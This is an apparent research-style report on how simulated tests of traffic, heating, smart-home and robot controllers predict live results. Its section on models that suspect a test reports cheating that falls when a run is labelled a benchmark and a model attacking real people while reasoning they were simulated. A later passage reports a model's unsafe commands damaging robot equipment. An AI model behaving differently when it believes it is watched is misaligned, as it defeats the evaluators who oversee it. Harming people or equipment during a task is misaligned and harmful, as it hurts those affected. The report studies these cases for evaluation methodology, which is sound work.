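All four differences made the controllers perform worse. Delayed actions typically did the most damage and forbidden switches were among the least harmful, but the effect also depended on the location.

At one junction in Bullhead City, Arizona, DQN's average travel time was 118 seconds in the training simulator, compared with about 184 for the fixed timetable. When the detectors in the second simulator covered only the last 100 metres before the stop line, DQN's average rose to 2,333 seconds, while the timetable, which doesn't use sensors, stayed at 183. With the same sensor limit at a junction in Cologne, DQN's average was only 17 seconds above its training result, and 13 of those seconds were there before the team limited the sensors.

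The size of a gap did not reliably predict how well a remedy would work. In the delay tests, the controller made a decision every 10 seconds, but each decision took effect 20 to 60 seconds later. This delay was the most damaging change, yet two methods recovered most of the loss by predicting what the traffic would be when each decision took effect. Broken sensors typically caused the smallest loss of any observation problem, but even the best remedy for them could leave DQN performing worse than with no remedy.

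The same remedy can also help at one location and do harm at another. The table shows DQN's results when the team added moderate random noise to the sensor readings. Domain randomization trains a controller on many randomly altered versions of the simulator, and reconstruction estimates the true reading from the noisy one.

| Network | Average travel time in training simulator | Added time, no remedy | Added time, domain randomization | Added time, reconstruction |
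|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bullhead City, 1 signal | 118 s | 989 s | 24 s | 22 s |
| Hangzhou, 16 signals | 355 s | 156 s | 351 s | 56 s |
| Ingolstadt, 1 signal | 30 s | 10 s | 65 s | 22 s |

In Bullhead City, both remedies removed nearly all of the added time. In Ingolstadt, where little time had been added, both made the controller worse. Across the benchmark, methods that estimated what had changed tended to work best, but not everywhere.

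The exact figures are less certain than the overall pattern. The team trained each controller only once per setting, so some differences may be due to chance. The team also scored each of these remedies on its five best checkpoints (saved stages of training), which makes the remedies look better than they would in normal use.

### Traffic that arrives while the model answers

Hosted language models add their own delay. *Large Language Models and Their Applications in Roadway Safety and Mobility Enhancement*, a review by Karim, Shi and colleagues (2025), lists response time among the unsolved problems of deployment. A simulator can hide this problem by stopping its clock until the model answers. The simulated cars then stay where they were when the software wrote the prompt, whether the model takes a second or a minute.

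At a real junction, cars keep arriving. If the model takes 8 seconds to answer and 0.5 vehicles arrive per second:

vehicles missing from the prompt = 0.5 × 8 = 4 on average

If the vehicles arrive independently of each other, there will be eight or more in about 5% of these waits.

Suppose the prompt lists six cars waiting on the north–south road and five on the east–west road, and the model gives north–south the green light. While it answers, one more car joins the north–south queue and three join the east–west queue. The queues are now seven and eight cars long, so a decision that was reasonable for the counts in the prompt now favours the shorter queue.

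To include this delay in a simulation, the team can record how long each answer takes and advance the simulated traffic by that time before changing the lights. It could also add the queues expected in 8 seconds' time to the prompt, following a remedy that worked in *Sim2Signal*. However, Al Rafi and colleagues did not test this with a language model, and they kept the delay constant within each setting, whereas a hosted model's response time varies from call to call.

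If the junction needs a decision every 10 seconds, an answer that takes 11 seconds is too late. The software then needs a fallback, such as keeping the current lights or following a fixed timetable. It should also discard the late answer, which is based on an earlier queue. If 5% of answers are late, the fallback will make 432 of the day's 8,640 decisions.

The fallback is part of the controller, so the team has to test it too. Keeping the current lights is usually harmless for one missed decision, but a ten-minute outage causes 60 misses in a row, and drivers on one road would face a red light throughout. A test with only occasional late answers would not reveal this, so the team should also simulate long interruptions and check what happens when the model starts responding again.

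An 8-second delay hardly matters for the office, but a one-hour outage starting just before the 07:15 call does. If the software keeps the old setpoint, the staff will arrive to a cold office. Falling back to the fixed timetable would keep them warm, but the office would save nothing compared with that timetable during the outage.

### Failed calls and running costs

Researchers can often repair a failed call in a simulation without affecting the result. A real environment gives them less time.

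| Problem | In a simulation | In live operation |
|---|---|---|
| Rate limit (the provider's cap on requests or tokens per minute) | The software waits and tries again with the clock stopped | 200 junctions with a call every 10 seconds make 1,200 calls a minute, and retries make answers late |
| Outage | The team restarts the episode later | The fallback has to take over |
| Malformed answer | The software asks again before the next step | A second 8-second answer misses a 10-second deadline |

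Restarting failed episodes can make a controller look more reliable than it is. If 0.5% of calls to the model fail, independently of each other, the chance that all 96 calls in an office day succeed is 0.995^96, or about 62%. If researchers rerun the other 38% of days until every call works, their final results include only days without a failed call.

Safety filters can also block or redirect a request. When Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it sent queries on some topics to another model, Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reported that the filters triggered in less than 5% of sessions on average, sometimes on harmless requests. In September, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 stated that the newer model's filters would still block some harmless uses.

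These safeguards mainly concern subjects such as cybersecurity and biology, so a heating prompt is unlikely to trigger them. A controller for equipment in a biology laboratory is more likely to trigger them, and the resulting redirect might not produce an error message.

Cost can also change which controller goes into use. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) gives a price of $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens. Suppose each call has a 100-token prompt and 530 tokens of output, including 500 of reasoning that the provider charges for:

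cost per call = 100 × $0.000008 + 530 × $0.00004 = $0.022

The controller would cost about $2 a day in the office and about $190 a day, or $69,000 a year, at a junction with a decision every 10 seconds. A research team can afford $1,900 for ten simulated days, but a city would probably choose a cheaper model or turn off the reasoning. The simulated result would then be for a different controller from the one the city uses.

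The optional fast mode generates tokens up to 2.5 times as quickly at double the price. Even if that speedup applied to the entire 8-second wait, the answer would still take 3.2 seconds, and an average of 1.6 vehicles would arrive in that time.

### When the model has seen the benchmark

A language model's training data may include the benchmark, which researchers call contamination. DQN and PressLight learn only from the simulator, but a language model may have been trained on public road layouts, traffic files and papers about the best signal timings for them. The Cologne, Ingolstadt and Hangzhou networks in *Sim2Signal* come from earlier public work.

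A control task, unlike a quiz, has no single correct answer for the model to recall, but memorized weather can still help it. If the office's 30 simulated days use a public weather file, that file may have been in the model's training data, and the model may have memorized that a cold Thursday morning turns warm by noon. It could then heat less that morning and save energy in a way that wouldn't work on a real Thursday.

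The office can check for contamination by testing the model on weather recorded after its training ended, or on slightly altered versions of the old files. A much smaller saving on the new weather would suggest contamination, but the new days might also just be harder, so the office should run the fixed timetable on both sets of days and compare the savings.

*Sim2Signal* also includes new networks from Tempe and Bullhead City, which are less likely to be in a language model's training data in this form. If a model did well only on the older networks, that would suggest it might have been trained on them. It wouldn't prove it, because the Bullhead City networks were among the hardest for DQN too.

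### When the model suspects a test

A model may also infer from its prompt that it is being tested. The prompt can contain obvious clues, such as an episode number, a count of remaining steps or the word "simulated".

The UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), published on 2 December, draws on tests of models before their release. In one alignment test, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated in 96% of cases, according to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控?* (2026). The test did not involve physical control, so the figure doesn't measure how often the model would suspect a test when choosing setpoints. It also counts cases in which the model considered the possibility, whether or not it believed it was being evaluated.

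A model that suspects it is being tested may still behave as it otherwise would. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) distinguishes a model's ability to recognise a test from how consistently it behaves when it does and doesn't believe it is in one. In Anthropic's audit of Mythos 5.2, 43% of transcripts scored high enough to link awareness of a test to a specific choice. But cheema argues that Anthropic gave little or no estimate of how much the model's behaviour changed, or whether it changed for better or worse.

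A small experiment suggests that the effect varies between models. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) put two Claude models in an environment designed to tempt them to cheat. Adding a line to the prompt saying that the environment was part of a benchmark reduced Fable 5.2's cheating from 34% of runs to 7%, but Fable 5.1's only from 57% to 53%. peralice calls the work very tentative and tested only one such line.

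A model can also mistake a real setting for a simulated one. During a UK AISI cybersecurity test in July 2026, Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the task. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the situation in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, and the model often reasoned, without good grounds, that its targets were simulated. The researchers advise testers to treat bad behaviour as important evidence even if the model's reasoning mentions a simulation. A heating controller that mistook a real office for a simulated one might accept a colder room than it otherwise would.

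The office can at least use the same prompt template in the simulator as in the building. It can then repeat the 30 simulated days with an added line saying that the run is a test, and check whether the setpoints change by more than they usually vary between runs. A clear change would be a warning that the model may behave differently in the building than in the simulator. If nothing changed, the model might be consistent, or it might have been responding as if in a test even without the added line.

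## How well have simulated results predicted live ones?

Researchers can measure how much a simulator's omissions matter by running the same controllers in the simulator and in live deployment, then comparing the scores. Such matched tests are rare for language-model-driven controllers. Most of the evidence comes from robots with other kinds of controller, and the agreement between simulated and live scores ranges from strong to non-existent.

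### Three measures of agreement

The sim-to-real correlation measures whether controllers that do better in simulation also tend to do better live. Kadian, Truong and colleagues (2019), in *Sim2Real Predictivity*, proposed it for navigation robots. It is the ordinary Pearson correlation between the simulated scores (*s*) and live scores (*r*) of several controllers:

correlation = Σ(*s* − mean *s*)(*r* − mean *r*) / √(Σ(*s* − mean *s*)² × Σ(*r* − mean *r*)²)

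The correlation between simulated and live scores is 1 if the live scores rise in a straight line with the simulated ones. *The Reality Gap in Robotics* (2025) explains that if the correlation is near 0, an improvement in simulation may have an unpredictable effect on the real machine.

Engineers often use a simulator only to choose between controllers, and then the order matters more than the exact scores. *Evaluating Real-World Robot Manipulation Policies in Simulation* (2024) proposed the mean maximum rank violation, which weights each ranking error by the difference in live performance, so that confusing two almost equal controllers counts for less than confusing a good one with a useless one. Each controller's violation is the largest live gap between it and any controller that the simulator put in the wrong order relative to it, and the metric is the average of these violations over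 all the controllers. A result of zero means that the simulator put every pair in the right order.

False clearance risk concerns individual passes instead of rankings. Zhan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *SimVerity*, define it as the probability that a controller fails live in a scenario that it passed in simulation:

false clearance risk = live failures after a simulated pass / all simulated passes with a live verdict

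### Three heating controllers tested twice

Suppose the office compares three heating controllers by the share of mornings on which the room reaches 21 °C by 08:00.

| Controller | Simulated | Live | Overstatement |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80% | 50% | 30 points |
| B | 70% | 45% | 25 points |
| C | 60% | 48% | 12 points |

The simulated scores average 70 and the live ones 47.7, so:

correlation = (10 × 2.33 + 0 × (−2.67) + (−10) × 0.33) / √(200 × 12.67) ≈ 0.40

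The simulator put only one pair, B and C, in the wrong order, and their live scores differ by 3 points. The largest violation is therefore 0 for A and 3 each for B and C:

mean maximum rank violation = (0 + 3 + 3) / 3 = 2 points

Although the correlation looks poor, the rank violation looks good, and it is the better guide here for choosing a controller because the simulator correctly identified A as the best and its one mistake would lose only 3 points. But an office that installed A expecting it to succeed on 80% of mornings would find that it failed on half of them.

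*A Practical Recipe Towards Improving Sim-and-Real Correlation for VLA Evaluation* (2026) warns that the correlation can be unstable when the live scores are close together. If C had succeeded on 44% of live mornings instead of 48%, the correlation would have been 0.93 and the rank violation zero. With 100 live mornings per controller, each live score has a standard error of about 5 points, so chance alone could easily produce that 4-point difference.

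Neither measure would show that the simulated scores were too high overall. If every live score fell by another 20 points, both results would stay the same. *SimFoundry* (2026) reports these two measures for simulated robot tests, and *H2RBench* (2026) adds a rank correlation, which also ignores the overall level. The average overstatement, 22 points in this example, must be calculated separately.

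The office can't calculate the false clearance risk from the table, because it depends on which mornings went wrong. Suppose the simulated and live tests of A covered the same 100 mornings. A passed 80 of them in simulation and failed 50 live. If A also failed live on all 20 mornings it failed in simulation, the other 30 live failures were among the 80 mornings it passed in simulation, and the risk is 37.5%. If A passed live on all 20, all 50 live failures were among those 80 mornings, and the risk is 62.5%. The office would have to compare the results morning by morning to find where the risk lies between these limits.

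### Correlations on real robots

Kadian and colleagues scanned a laboratory in three dimensions, built a virtual copy and tested nine navigation models in both. The same code ran the simulated and real robots, which had to stop within 20 cm of a goal. With the simulator settings from a 2019 competition, the correlation between simulated and real success was only 0.18. The correlation was 0.603 for a score that also rewards short routes, but 9 of the 36 pairs of models changed order between simulation and reality.

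The main cause was that a simulated robot could slide along a wall after hitting it, and the models had learned to use this as a shortcut. The real robot stopped when it touched a wall. After the team changed this and a few other settings, the correlations rose to 0.844 for success and 0.875 for the route score, and the number of reversed pairs fell to five. However, the team had searched for settings that gave a high correlation, so the agreement might be lower for new models or in another room.

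A simulator also predicts live results better if it contains the same tasks. In *What do we learn from a large-scale study of pre-trained visual representations* (2023), scores on a general simulated benchmark correlated at −0.475 with real robot results, so models that did better in simulation tended to do worse on the robots. With simulations that mirrored the real tasks, the correlation was 0.895.

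Neither study used a language model as the controller. Their high correlations also apply only to the simulators, tasks and models tested, so they would not justify trusting the office's heating simulator.

### Lamps that were still on

The *SimVerity* tests of August 2026 are closer to the office controller because they involve software agents that operate devices in a building. Zhan and colleagues ran matching scenarios in SimuHome, a smart-home simulator, and in a real home with smart lamps and sensors. In the main lamp test, the simulator passed all 240 trials.

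The home's software can report that a lamp is off while it is still lit, so the team used a camera to check the lamps independently. In each session they first tested whether the camera could tell a lit lamp from an unlit one. In bright midday light it sometimes could not, and the team recorded those cases as missing evidence and did not count them as agreement.

Zhan and colleagues then judged the same 240 physical trials in four ways:

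| Condition for success | Live failures | False clearance risk |
|---|---|---|
| The new state had registered when the command returned as complete | 240 | 100% |
| The home's software reported the new state at the time of the check | 20 | 8.3% |
| The camera saw the new state at the time of the check | 42 | 17.5% |
| The lamp was in the right state after everything had settled | 0 | 0% |

All 42 failures on camera occurred within a second of the command. In checks made up to a quarter of a second after the command, only commands to switch a lamp off failed.

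These trials followed fixed plans, with no language model choosing the actions. The team also ran 32 physical trials with a planning agent that used an open-weight model, DeepSeek-R1 32B. As in the fixed-plan trials, the camera recorded failures, 12 in all, but every lamp ended in the right state. The 12 in 32 isn't directly comparable with the 42 in 240, because the team timed the agent's checks from the agent's last action.

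A matched test is possible only if the agent does the same thing in both settings. An agent of a different design, running on a small local model, took the expected actions in 23 of 32 physical trials (72%). This was below the team's 80% threshold, so the team did not report a false clearance risk for that agent. In simulation, moving the same agent design to Grok 4.5 on xAI's servers raised the share of matching runs from 52–88% to 100%. The move changed the model, the provider and the serving software together, so the test can't show which made the difference.

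### Why the time of the check matters

A simulator can switch a lamp off in one step, but in a real home the command takes time to reach the lamp and the lamp takes time to go dark. In a pilot test, Zhan and colleagues checked a lamp a tenth of a second after the command to switch it off, and a camera showed it still lit in all five trials. Once everything had settled, it was off in all five. Timing can matter within a simulator too. Zhan and colleagues cite a SimuHome result in which waiting three seconds before the check raised one agent's success rate with lights from 44% to 62%.

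A lamp that turns off half a second late is harmless in most homes. The delay matters more if an agent reads the old state and acts on it, for instance by repeating a command. Some delays are also much longer, as when a television came on without a command from the home's software and the software's record of it stayed out of date for at least about 160 seconds.

In the office, suppose the model raises the setpoint to 21 °C at 07:15. The simulated room reaches that temperature at 07:40 and the real room at 07:55. The simulated room would pass a check at 07:45, but the real room would fail it. Both would pass a check at 08:00, when the staff arrive. The later check is better if the aim is a warm office at 08:00, but the simulator is still off by 15 minutes, which could cause a failure on a colder morning.

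### Predicting which passes will fail

Zhan and colleagues also tested whether they could predict false clearances. From the earlier trials they estimated a failure risk for each combination of success condition, device path, and stage or direction of the action:

estimated risk = (failures + 0.5) / (passes + 1)

Three failures after ten passes would give an estimate of 3.5/11, or 32%. The team fixed these estimates before applying them to a new physical path in which a door sensor triggered a lamp.

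They evaluated the predictions with the Brier score, which is the average over the trials of the squared difference between the predicted risk and the outcome (1 for a failure, 0 for a success). A lower score means better predictions.

| Prediction method | 36 trials in natural light | 96 trials with curtains controlling the light |
|---|---|---|
| Assume a 1% risk after every pass | 0.191 | 0.317 |
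| Use one failure rate for each path and check time | 0.162 | 0.200 |
| Look up each device's past response times | 0.164 | 0.034 |
| Use *SimVerity*'s risk estimates | 0.111 | 0.088 |

*SimVerity*'s estimates beat the rates for path and check time in all eleven sessions. But when the curtains controlled the light, the device lookup did better in seven of eight sessions. Detailed records of each device may therefore be the best guide while conditions stay the same.

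The passes in this test came from an intermediate stage in which the home's real software controlled virtual devices, not from the simulator. The result shows that the team could predict some failures between the software and the physical lamp, but not how well the same method would predict failures after a pass in SimuHome. All the prediction tests took place in one home, and six of the eight later sessions had identical outcomes, so the eleven wins are weaker evidence than eleven independent tests would be.

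The risk varied greatly between buildings. Zhan and colleagues ran 200 more trials in an office and a second home, on different equipment. In these trials, the new state had always registered by the time the command returned as complete, but in the first home it had not yet registered at that point in any of the 240 lamp trials. The software at the new sites changed a device's reported state only after the device had confirmed the command. The cameras there could not time events to within a second, so these trials can't show whether the lamps also went dark late.

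### A second simulator that missed the same failures

Requiring a pass from two simulators may not catch false clearances. Zhan and colleagues tried this after the physical tests by running 160 of the lamp trials through a second smart-home simulator, S5-HES, and comparing its verdicts with the stored physical results. The two simulators agreed whenever both could produce a verdict, and both passed trials that had failed on camera.

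S5-HES advances time in steps of a tenth of a second, so it could not evaluate the checks made after a twentieth of a second. That left 120 trials, of which 21 (17.5%) failed on camera, compared with 30 of 160 (18.75%) with SimuHome alone. S5-HES detected none of the failures that SimuHome had missed. Requiring a pass in both simulators reduced the risk by 1.25 percentage points only because a quarter of the trials had no S5-HES result.

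Disagreement between two simulators can still be useful if their designers made different simplifications. But for the office, a second heating simulator that also left out the windows would be little help in predicting what happens when staff open them.

### GPT-6 Astra on simulated and real arms

RoboDojo, the benchmark that Zhang and colleagues used for their robot-arm tests, has 42 simulated tasks and a separate programme of real ones. In simulation, GPT-6 Astra had a success rate of 22.48%, higher than all 40 policies on the public leaderboard, which had been trained specifically to control robots. The best of these, DM0.5, succeeded in 19.34% of episodes. GPT-5.5 reached only 0.88% through the same interface, so GPT-6 Astra's lead does not extend to language models in general.

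The language models also received a written description of each task and its scoring stages, so the comparison with the public policies is not completely even. GPT-6 Astra's results varied widely between tasks. It succeeded in 60% of attempts to push a T-shaped block into position, while no public policy exceeded 0.7%. It built a tower in 2% of attempts, compared with 78.7% for the best public policy. On the tasks that required precision, it averaged 4%, while DM0.5 averaged 16.75%.

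Zhang and colleagues stopped the official real-robot programme early, after GPT-6 Astra's repeated unsafe commands had damaged equipment. They kept records of 33 trials on 12 tasks, with one to four trials per task on three types of arm. Only one trial, in which the robot stacked bowls, was a complete success, and four others earned partial credit.

One success in 33 is 3%, about a seventh of the simulated rate, but this doesn't measure how well simulated performance transfers to live use, because the 33 trials are a selected sample from a programme that stopped early and the tasks were not the full simulated set. The damage is stronger evidence, because even a few incidents show that the controller could issue dangerous commands. This danger can't be seen in a simulated success rate, where collisions and harmless misses both count as failures.

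Three of the public policies do have official results from both parts of RoboDojo:

| Policy | Simulated success, 42 tasks | Live success, 18 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| OpenWAM-α | 11.92% | 24.40% |
| Pi-05 | 6.91% | 12.80% |
| InternVLA-A1 | 1.08% | 7.20% |

The three policies rank in the same order in simulation and live, with a correlation of 0.97 and a mean maximum rank violation of zero. All three did better live, whereas the usual worry is that policies will do worse. But the real tasks may have been easier, and the two orders would match by chance one time in six. All three were trained robot policies, so their results can't show whether GPT-6 Astra would keep its lead on real arms.

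XDOF's live average for GPT-6 Astra, 19.6%, is close to the simulated 22.48%. But the robots and tasks were different, so this could easily be a coincidence.

### Simulated buildings and one real office

Building control has hardly any live evidence to compare with the simulations. *Large Language Models for HVAC Operations in Building Energy Systems* (Neubauer, Hong and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 66 peer-reviewed studies of language models in heating, ventilation and air conditioning, published between 2023 and March 2026. Of the 15 that were mainly about control, 12 used only simulation, one used past data from a real commercial system, and two reported on the same trial in a real office. None of the 66 studies described sustained use in a working building.

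Even the label "field study" needs checking. One team called its work on a hospital's cooling plant a field study, but Neubauer and colleagues found that the controller had run in a simulation calibrated to the plant.

*ThermoLLM* (Bhatt, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a typical simulated test. A language model chose heating and cooling setpoints for five zones of a building every 15 minutes, the same interval as in the invented office. The controller had the best balance of energy and comfort in all six combinations of climate and season. This is evidence that its advantage didn't depend on one kind of weather, but all six tests used the same simulated building.

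In *Office-in-the-Loop*, Sawada, Mizuno and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4 choose temperatures for seven air-conditioning units in a real office in Yokohama, Japan. The room was 322 square metres, and about 19 people worked there on an average day. The prompt included sensor readings, earlier results and the workers' own comfort ratings. The model made a decision every two hours during the working day. Each time, the software collected ten answers and used the most common setting, which human operators double-checked.

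Electricity use was 47.92% lower than with the baseline, and the workers' ratings were 26.36% closer to comfortable. A second version added another model, which described an overhead map of the room showing the temperatures and the workers' positions. This version cut electricity use by 34.97%.

The baseline was the existing system in automatic mode, with a constant setpoint of 23 °C. GPT-4 sometimes set it to 20 °C, and switched units off when people nearby said they were comfortable. A lower fixed setpoint and a simple rule for switching off units might have achieved part of the saving, but the trial did not test such a controller. Sawada and colleagues cite an earlier trial in another real office, where a conventional predictive controller cut energy use by 40% over two months. A large saving over a simple baseline is therefore possible without a language model.

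The trial ran from 15 January to 9 February and from 26 February to 8 March 2024. Neubauer and colleagues describe the two periods as spanning about 7.5 weeks, which includes the gap of more than two weeks between them. The periods contain 30 weekdays, divided among the baseline and the two versions of the controller.

With so few days, the weather could affect the comparison. In the team's statistical analysis, each extra degree outdoors went with a fall of about 6.4 kWh in electricity use, against a daily average of 54.1 kWh. After adjusting for outdoor temperature and the number of people, the analysis still found significantly lower use with both versions. Mild weather is therefore unlikely to explain the whole saving, but the exact size of the saving is uncertain because the data cover one winter in one office.

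The trial had no matched simulation, so we can't tell from it whether a simulator would have predicted the 47.92% saving. Sawada and colleagues mention an earlier study in which ChatGPT saved 16.8% in a simulated office, but that study used a different building and control set-up, so the lower figure doesn't show that simulations understate savings. The live result also doesn't directly support the invented office's controller, because that controller makes 96 decisions a day with no human check.

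Rasheed and colleagues provide live evidence on a much smaller scale, from a greenhouse. The best GPT-4o controller followed the target temperature about as well as a conventional predictive controller, although it used the heater and fan more. The "sim-to-real" in the study's title refers to a different controller, which learned by trial and error in a computer model of the greenhouse before the team moved it to the real one. The language-model controllers have no simulated results to compare with their live ones.

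The team could fairly easily have added a matched test, because it had already built several computer models of the greenhouse. It could have had GPT-4o control one of them with the same target temperatures, then compared the simulated and live errors. The sensor's uncertainty of half a degree would still have hidden small differences.

### A simulated vending machine and a real shop

Two well-known tests of language models in business appear to form a pair, one simulated and one live. In *Vending-Bench*, which Andon Labs published in February 2025, a model runs a simulated vending machine. It starts with $500, orders stock, sets prices and pays a daily fee. Claude 3.5 Sonnet finished with an average of about $2,200 over five runs, but ended its worst run with slightly less than $500.

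In Project Vend, Anthropic and Andon Labs let Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month in spring 2025. The shop lost money. The model sold some goods below cost, and customers persuaded it to give discounts.

The gap between the large simulated profit and the live loss may not be due only to the change of setting, because the two tests also used different models, tools and products. The simulated customers bought according to a demand formula, whereas Anthropic's employees could message the model and haggle. The live result also comes from a single run, and even in the simulator one run in five had lost money.

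A matched pair of simulated and live tests would need the same model version, instructions, tools, stock and starting money, with several runs of each. The simulator would also need customers who ask for discounts, since the real customers did and the discounts cost the shop money.

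## What can a simulation study claim?

Suppose the office team has only simulated results but writes in its abstract, "Our controller cuts office energy use by 20%." A reader could take this as the result of one simulation or as a prediction that a real office will use 20% less energy, which would need far more evidence.

### Five claims of rising strength

At its weakest, the sentence means only that a recorded run gave this result. To support that, the team needs a complete log and a replay that reproduces the 20%. The claim fails if the log doesn't describe one unbroken run. For example, if the software crashed at noon on the ninth day and the team restarted that day with new model calls, the log could show the day as continuous when it wasn't.

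A stronger claim is that a particular model snapshot performs at a certain level in a particular simulator. Because repeated runs differ, the team needs new model calls on many simulated days, with some days repeated, and an estimate of the error. The claim fails if the provider switched the model alias to another snapshot during the study.

The team may also claim that its method beats a baseline in that simulator, but only if it runs both on the same days under the same rules. A typical mistake is to spend weeks improving the team's own controller but take the baseline's settings from a manual.

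To claim that the advantage holds across models and simulators, the team needs to test models from several developers in simulators that different people built with different simplifications. Agreement between simulators can still mislead if they all leave out the same thing, as when a second smart-home simulator missed the same lamp failures as SimuHome. In *Comparative Field Deployment of Model-Based Reinforcement Learning and Model Predictive Control*, Mulayim, Pergantis and colleagues (2025) note that simulation studies have reached conflicting results about whether buildings are controlled better by predictive control, which plans ahead with a model of the building, or by reinforcement learning, which improves by trial and error.

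The strongest claim is that the result will hold in a stated deployment, such as this office from January to March. Supporting it requires live evidence from that office or similar ones, in similar conditions. A trial in a mild November could still mislead if the boiler reaches its maximum output only in a hard frost.

This order is approximate. An office that will run one model snapshot in one building doesn't need to know whether other models would perform as well, but a researcher who recommends the method to others does.

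### Valid for a stated purpose

Simulation specialists have long held that a simulator can be valid only for a particular purpose. Sargent (2013), in *Verification and validation of simulation models*, defines validity as sufficient accuracy for the model's intended purpose, where "model" means the simulated building, not the language model. If the purpose is to answer several questions, the team has to judge validity separately for each.

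| Question about the office | What the simulator must get right | Acceptable error, for example |
|---|---|---|
| Which of two controllers uses less energy over a winter? | Heat loss, sunshine, heat from people and computers | 2 percentage points in the difference |
| Will the room reach 21 °C by 08:00? | How fast the boiler and radiators warm the room | 10 minutes |
| Will the boiler switch on and off too often? | The boiler's safety timer and the thermostat's switching | One start a day |

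A simulator could be good enough for the first question and useless for the third. Sargent recommends setting the acceptable error before development starts or very early on. A team that sets it later may be tempted to accept whatever error it finds.

Sargent separates validation from verification, which checks that the computer program correctly implements the intended model. The office's simulator could pass verification even if the intended model leaves out the windows that staff can open.

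Validity also depends on the conditions. According to Sargent, a model is invalid if it isn't accurate enough under even one set of its intended conditions, and success under many sets doesn't guarantee that it is valid everywhere. This matters when the controller is new. The office could check its simulator against last January's records, but that winter a timetable changed the setpoint twice a day. A language model may change it dozens of times a day, and the records don't show how the real boiler would respond to that.

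A simulator's developers often decide whether it is valid. Sargent considers it usually better for the simulator's users or an independent third party to decide. In the office, the building's manager could decide, since they know which rooms are always cold.

### Matching the evidence to the decision

Engineering standards add that the evidence should match what is at stake. NASA's *Standard for Models and Simulations* (NASA-STD-7009B, 2024) drew on findings from the investigation into the loss of the space shuttle Columbia. It rates each use of a simulation by the consequence of a wrong decision and by how much the decision depends on the simulation.

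| Influence of the simulation | Negligible consequence | Minor | Moderate | Significant | Catastrophic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Controlling (no other evidence) | Green | Yellow | Red | Red | Red |
| Significant | Green | Yellow | Yellow | Red | Red |
| Moderate | Green | Yellow | Yellow | Yellow | Red |
| Minor | Green | Green | Green | Yellow | Yellow |
| Negligible | Green | Green | Green | Green | Yellow |

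Uses in red boxes are clear candidates for all of the standard's requirements. The project's managers and NASA's technical authority decide together on uses in yellow boxes. Uses in green boxes have no critical need for the requirements.

A cold office is a minor consequence, so a decision about heating it that rests on simulation alone falls in a yellow box. A decision made the same way about a road junction, where people could die, falls in a red one. If the city also has some test results from the real junction, the decision depends less on the simulation, whose influence may drop to minor, and the box becomes yellow.

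The standard also grades validation from 0 to 4. Level 2 requires the key outputs to agree with data from a sufficiently similar system. Level 3 requires agreement with data from the real system in a representative environment, and level 4 requires agreement over the system's full operating range in its real environment. An office simulator checked only against a similar building would reach level 2 at best.

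The American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME) applies the same principle to medical devices in *Assessing Credibility of Computational Modeling through Verification and Validation* (2018), known as V&V 40. Under V&V 40, a simulation should be more credible the more a decision relies on it and the more serious the consequences would be if that decision were wrong.

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has based its own guidance on V&V 40. In FDA's *Assessing the Credibility of Computational Modeling and Simulation in Medical Device Submissions* (2024), a webinar on that guidance, the first step is to state a precise question about the real world, such as whether a metal implant resists fatigue fracture under the worst load its makers expect. "Is the device safe?" is too broad. The manufacturer then describes the simulation's role in answering the question, assesses the risk, and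 plans tests to match that risk. At low risk, it might compare the simulation with one physical sample, and at high risk, with a statistically meaningful number of samples.

The office's question should be equally narrow. It could be "Will the room be at least 20 °C at 08:00 on workdays when it is no colder than −5 °C outside?" rather than "Does the controller work?"

These standards assess the simulator but not the language model. FDA's guidance excludes stand-alone machine-learning models. NASA's (2026) handbook on applying the standard covers AI that predicts how a real system responds but excludes generative AI tools. A team could follow either document for the simulated building and still have no procedure for a controller whose language model the provider can change overnight.

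### Rules for a fair comparison

If the claim is that one method beats another, its strength depends mostly on how evenly the team treated the two. Five rules cover most of what can go wrong:

- **Same snapshot.** If both methods use a language model, they should use the same dated version with the same settings.
- **Same period.** The team should alternate the runs, so that an unannounced change at the provider affects both methods.
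- **Same scenarios.** Both methods should get the same weather, staff movements and starting temperatures.
- **Equal tuning effort.** Both should get the same number of attempts and a similar amount of working time.
- **A strong conventional baseline.** At least one competitor should be the best ordinary controller that a competent engineer would install.

Tuning a language-model controller more than its baseline can make the controller look better when it isn't. Suppose a team tries 20 equally good prompts, and each prompt's measured average saving has an independent random error with a standard deviation of 1 percentage point. On average, the prompt with the highest measured saving will look about 1.9 points better than it is. A baseline tried only once has no such upward bias. The team can avoid this bias by choosing the prompt on one set of days and measuring its saving on another. It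 should also tune the baseline on the first set.

The methods should also provide equal comfort, since a controller can always save energy by leaving the room colder. In steady conditions, heat loss is proportional to the difference between the indoor and outdoor temperatures. When it is 1 °C outside, holding the room at 19 °C instead of 21 °C reduces the loss from 20 units to 18, a 10% saving that requires no better control. When Mulayim and colleagues tested two controllers in a real house, the one with the slightly larger saving also kept the house cooler, and the occupants reported discomfort three times.

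The *ThermoLLM* study follows some of these rules well. Bhatt and colleagues compared their system with DARLIN, another language-model controller for buildings, and gave both the same OpenAI model and settings. They also shortened DARLIN's control interval from 30 minutes to 15 to match their own, which may have put DARLIN at a disadvantage, since its designers had developed it for the longer interval. In five repeated runs of one summer week in Arizona, *ThermoLLM* used 9% less energy on average than DARLIN and broke the comfort limits less often. Since both used the same language model, the advantage must come from something else in the design, probably the way *ThermoLLM* describes the building to the model.

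The conventional baselines varied in strength. In Chicago in January, the rule-based controller broke the comfort limits in 62% of occupied samples, compared with 5% for *ThermoLLM*, so a modest change to the baseline's rules might have helped a great deal. The predictive controller and the reinforcement-learning controller that the team trained separately for each place and season were harder to beat. But Bhatt and colleagues did not test ordinary code choosing the setpoints from the same information, so the results don't show how much the language model contributed.

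### What a weak baseline hides

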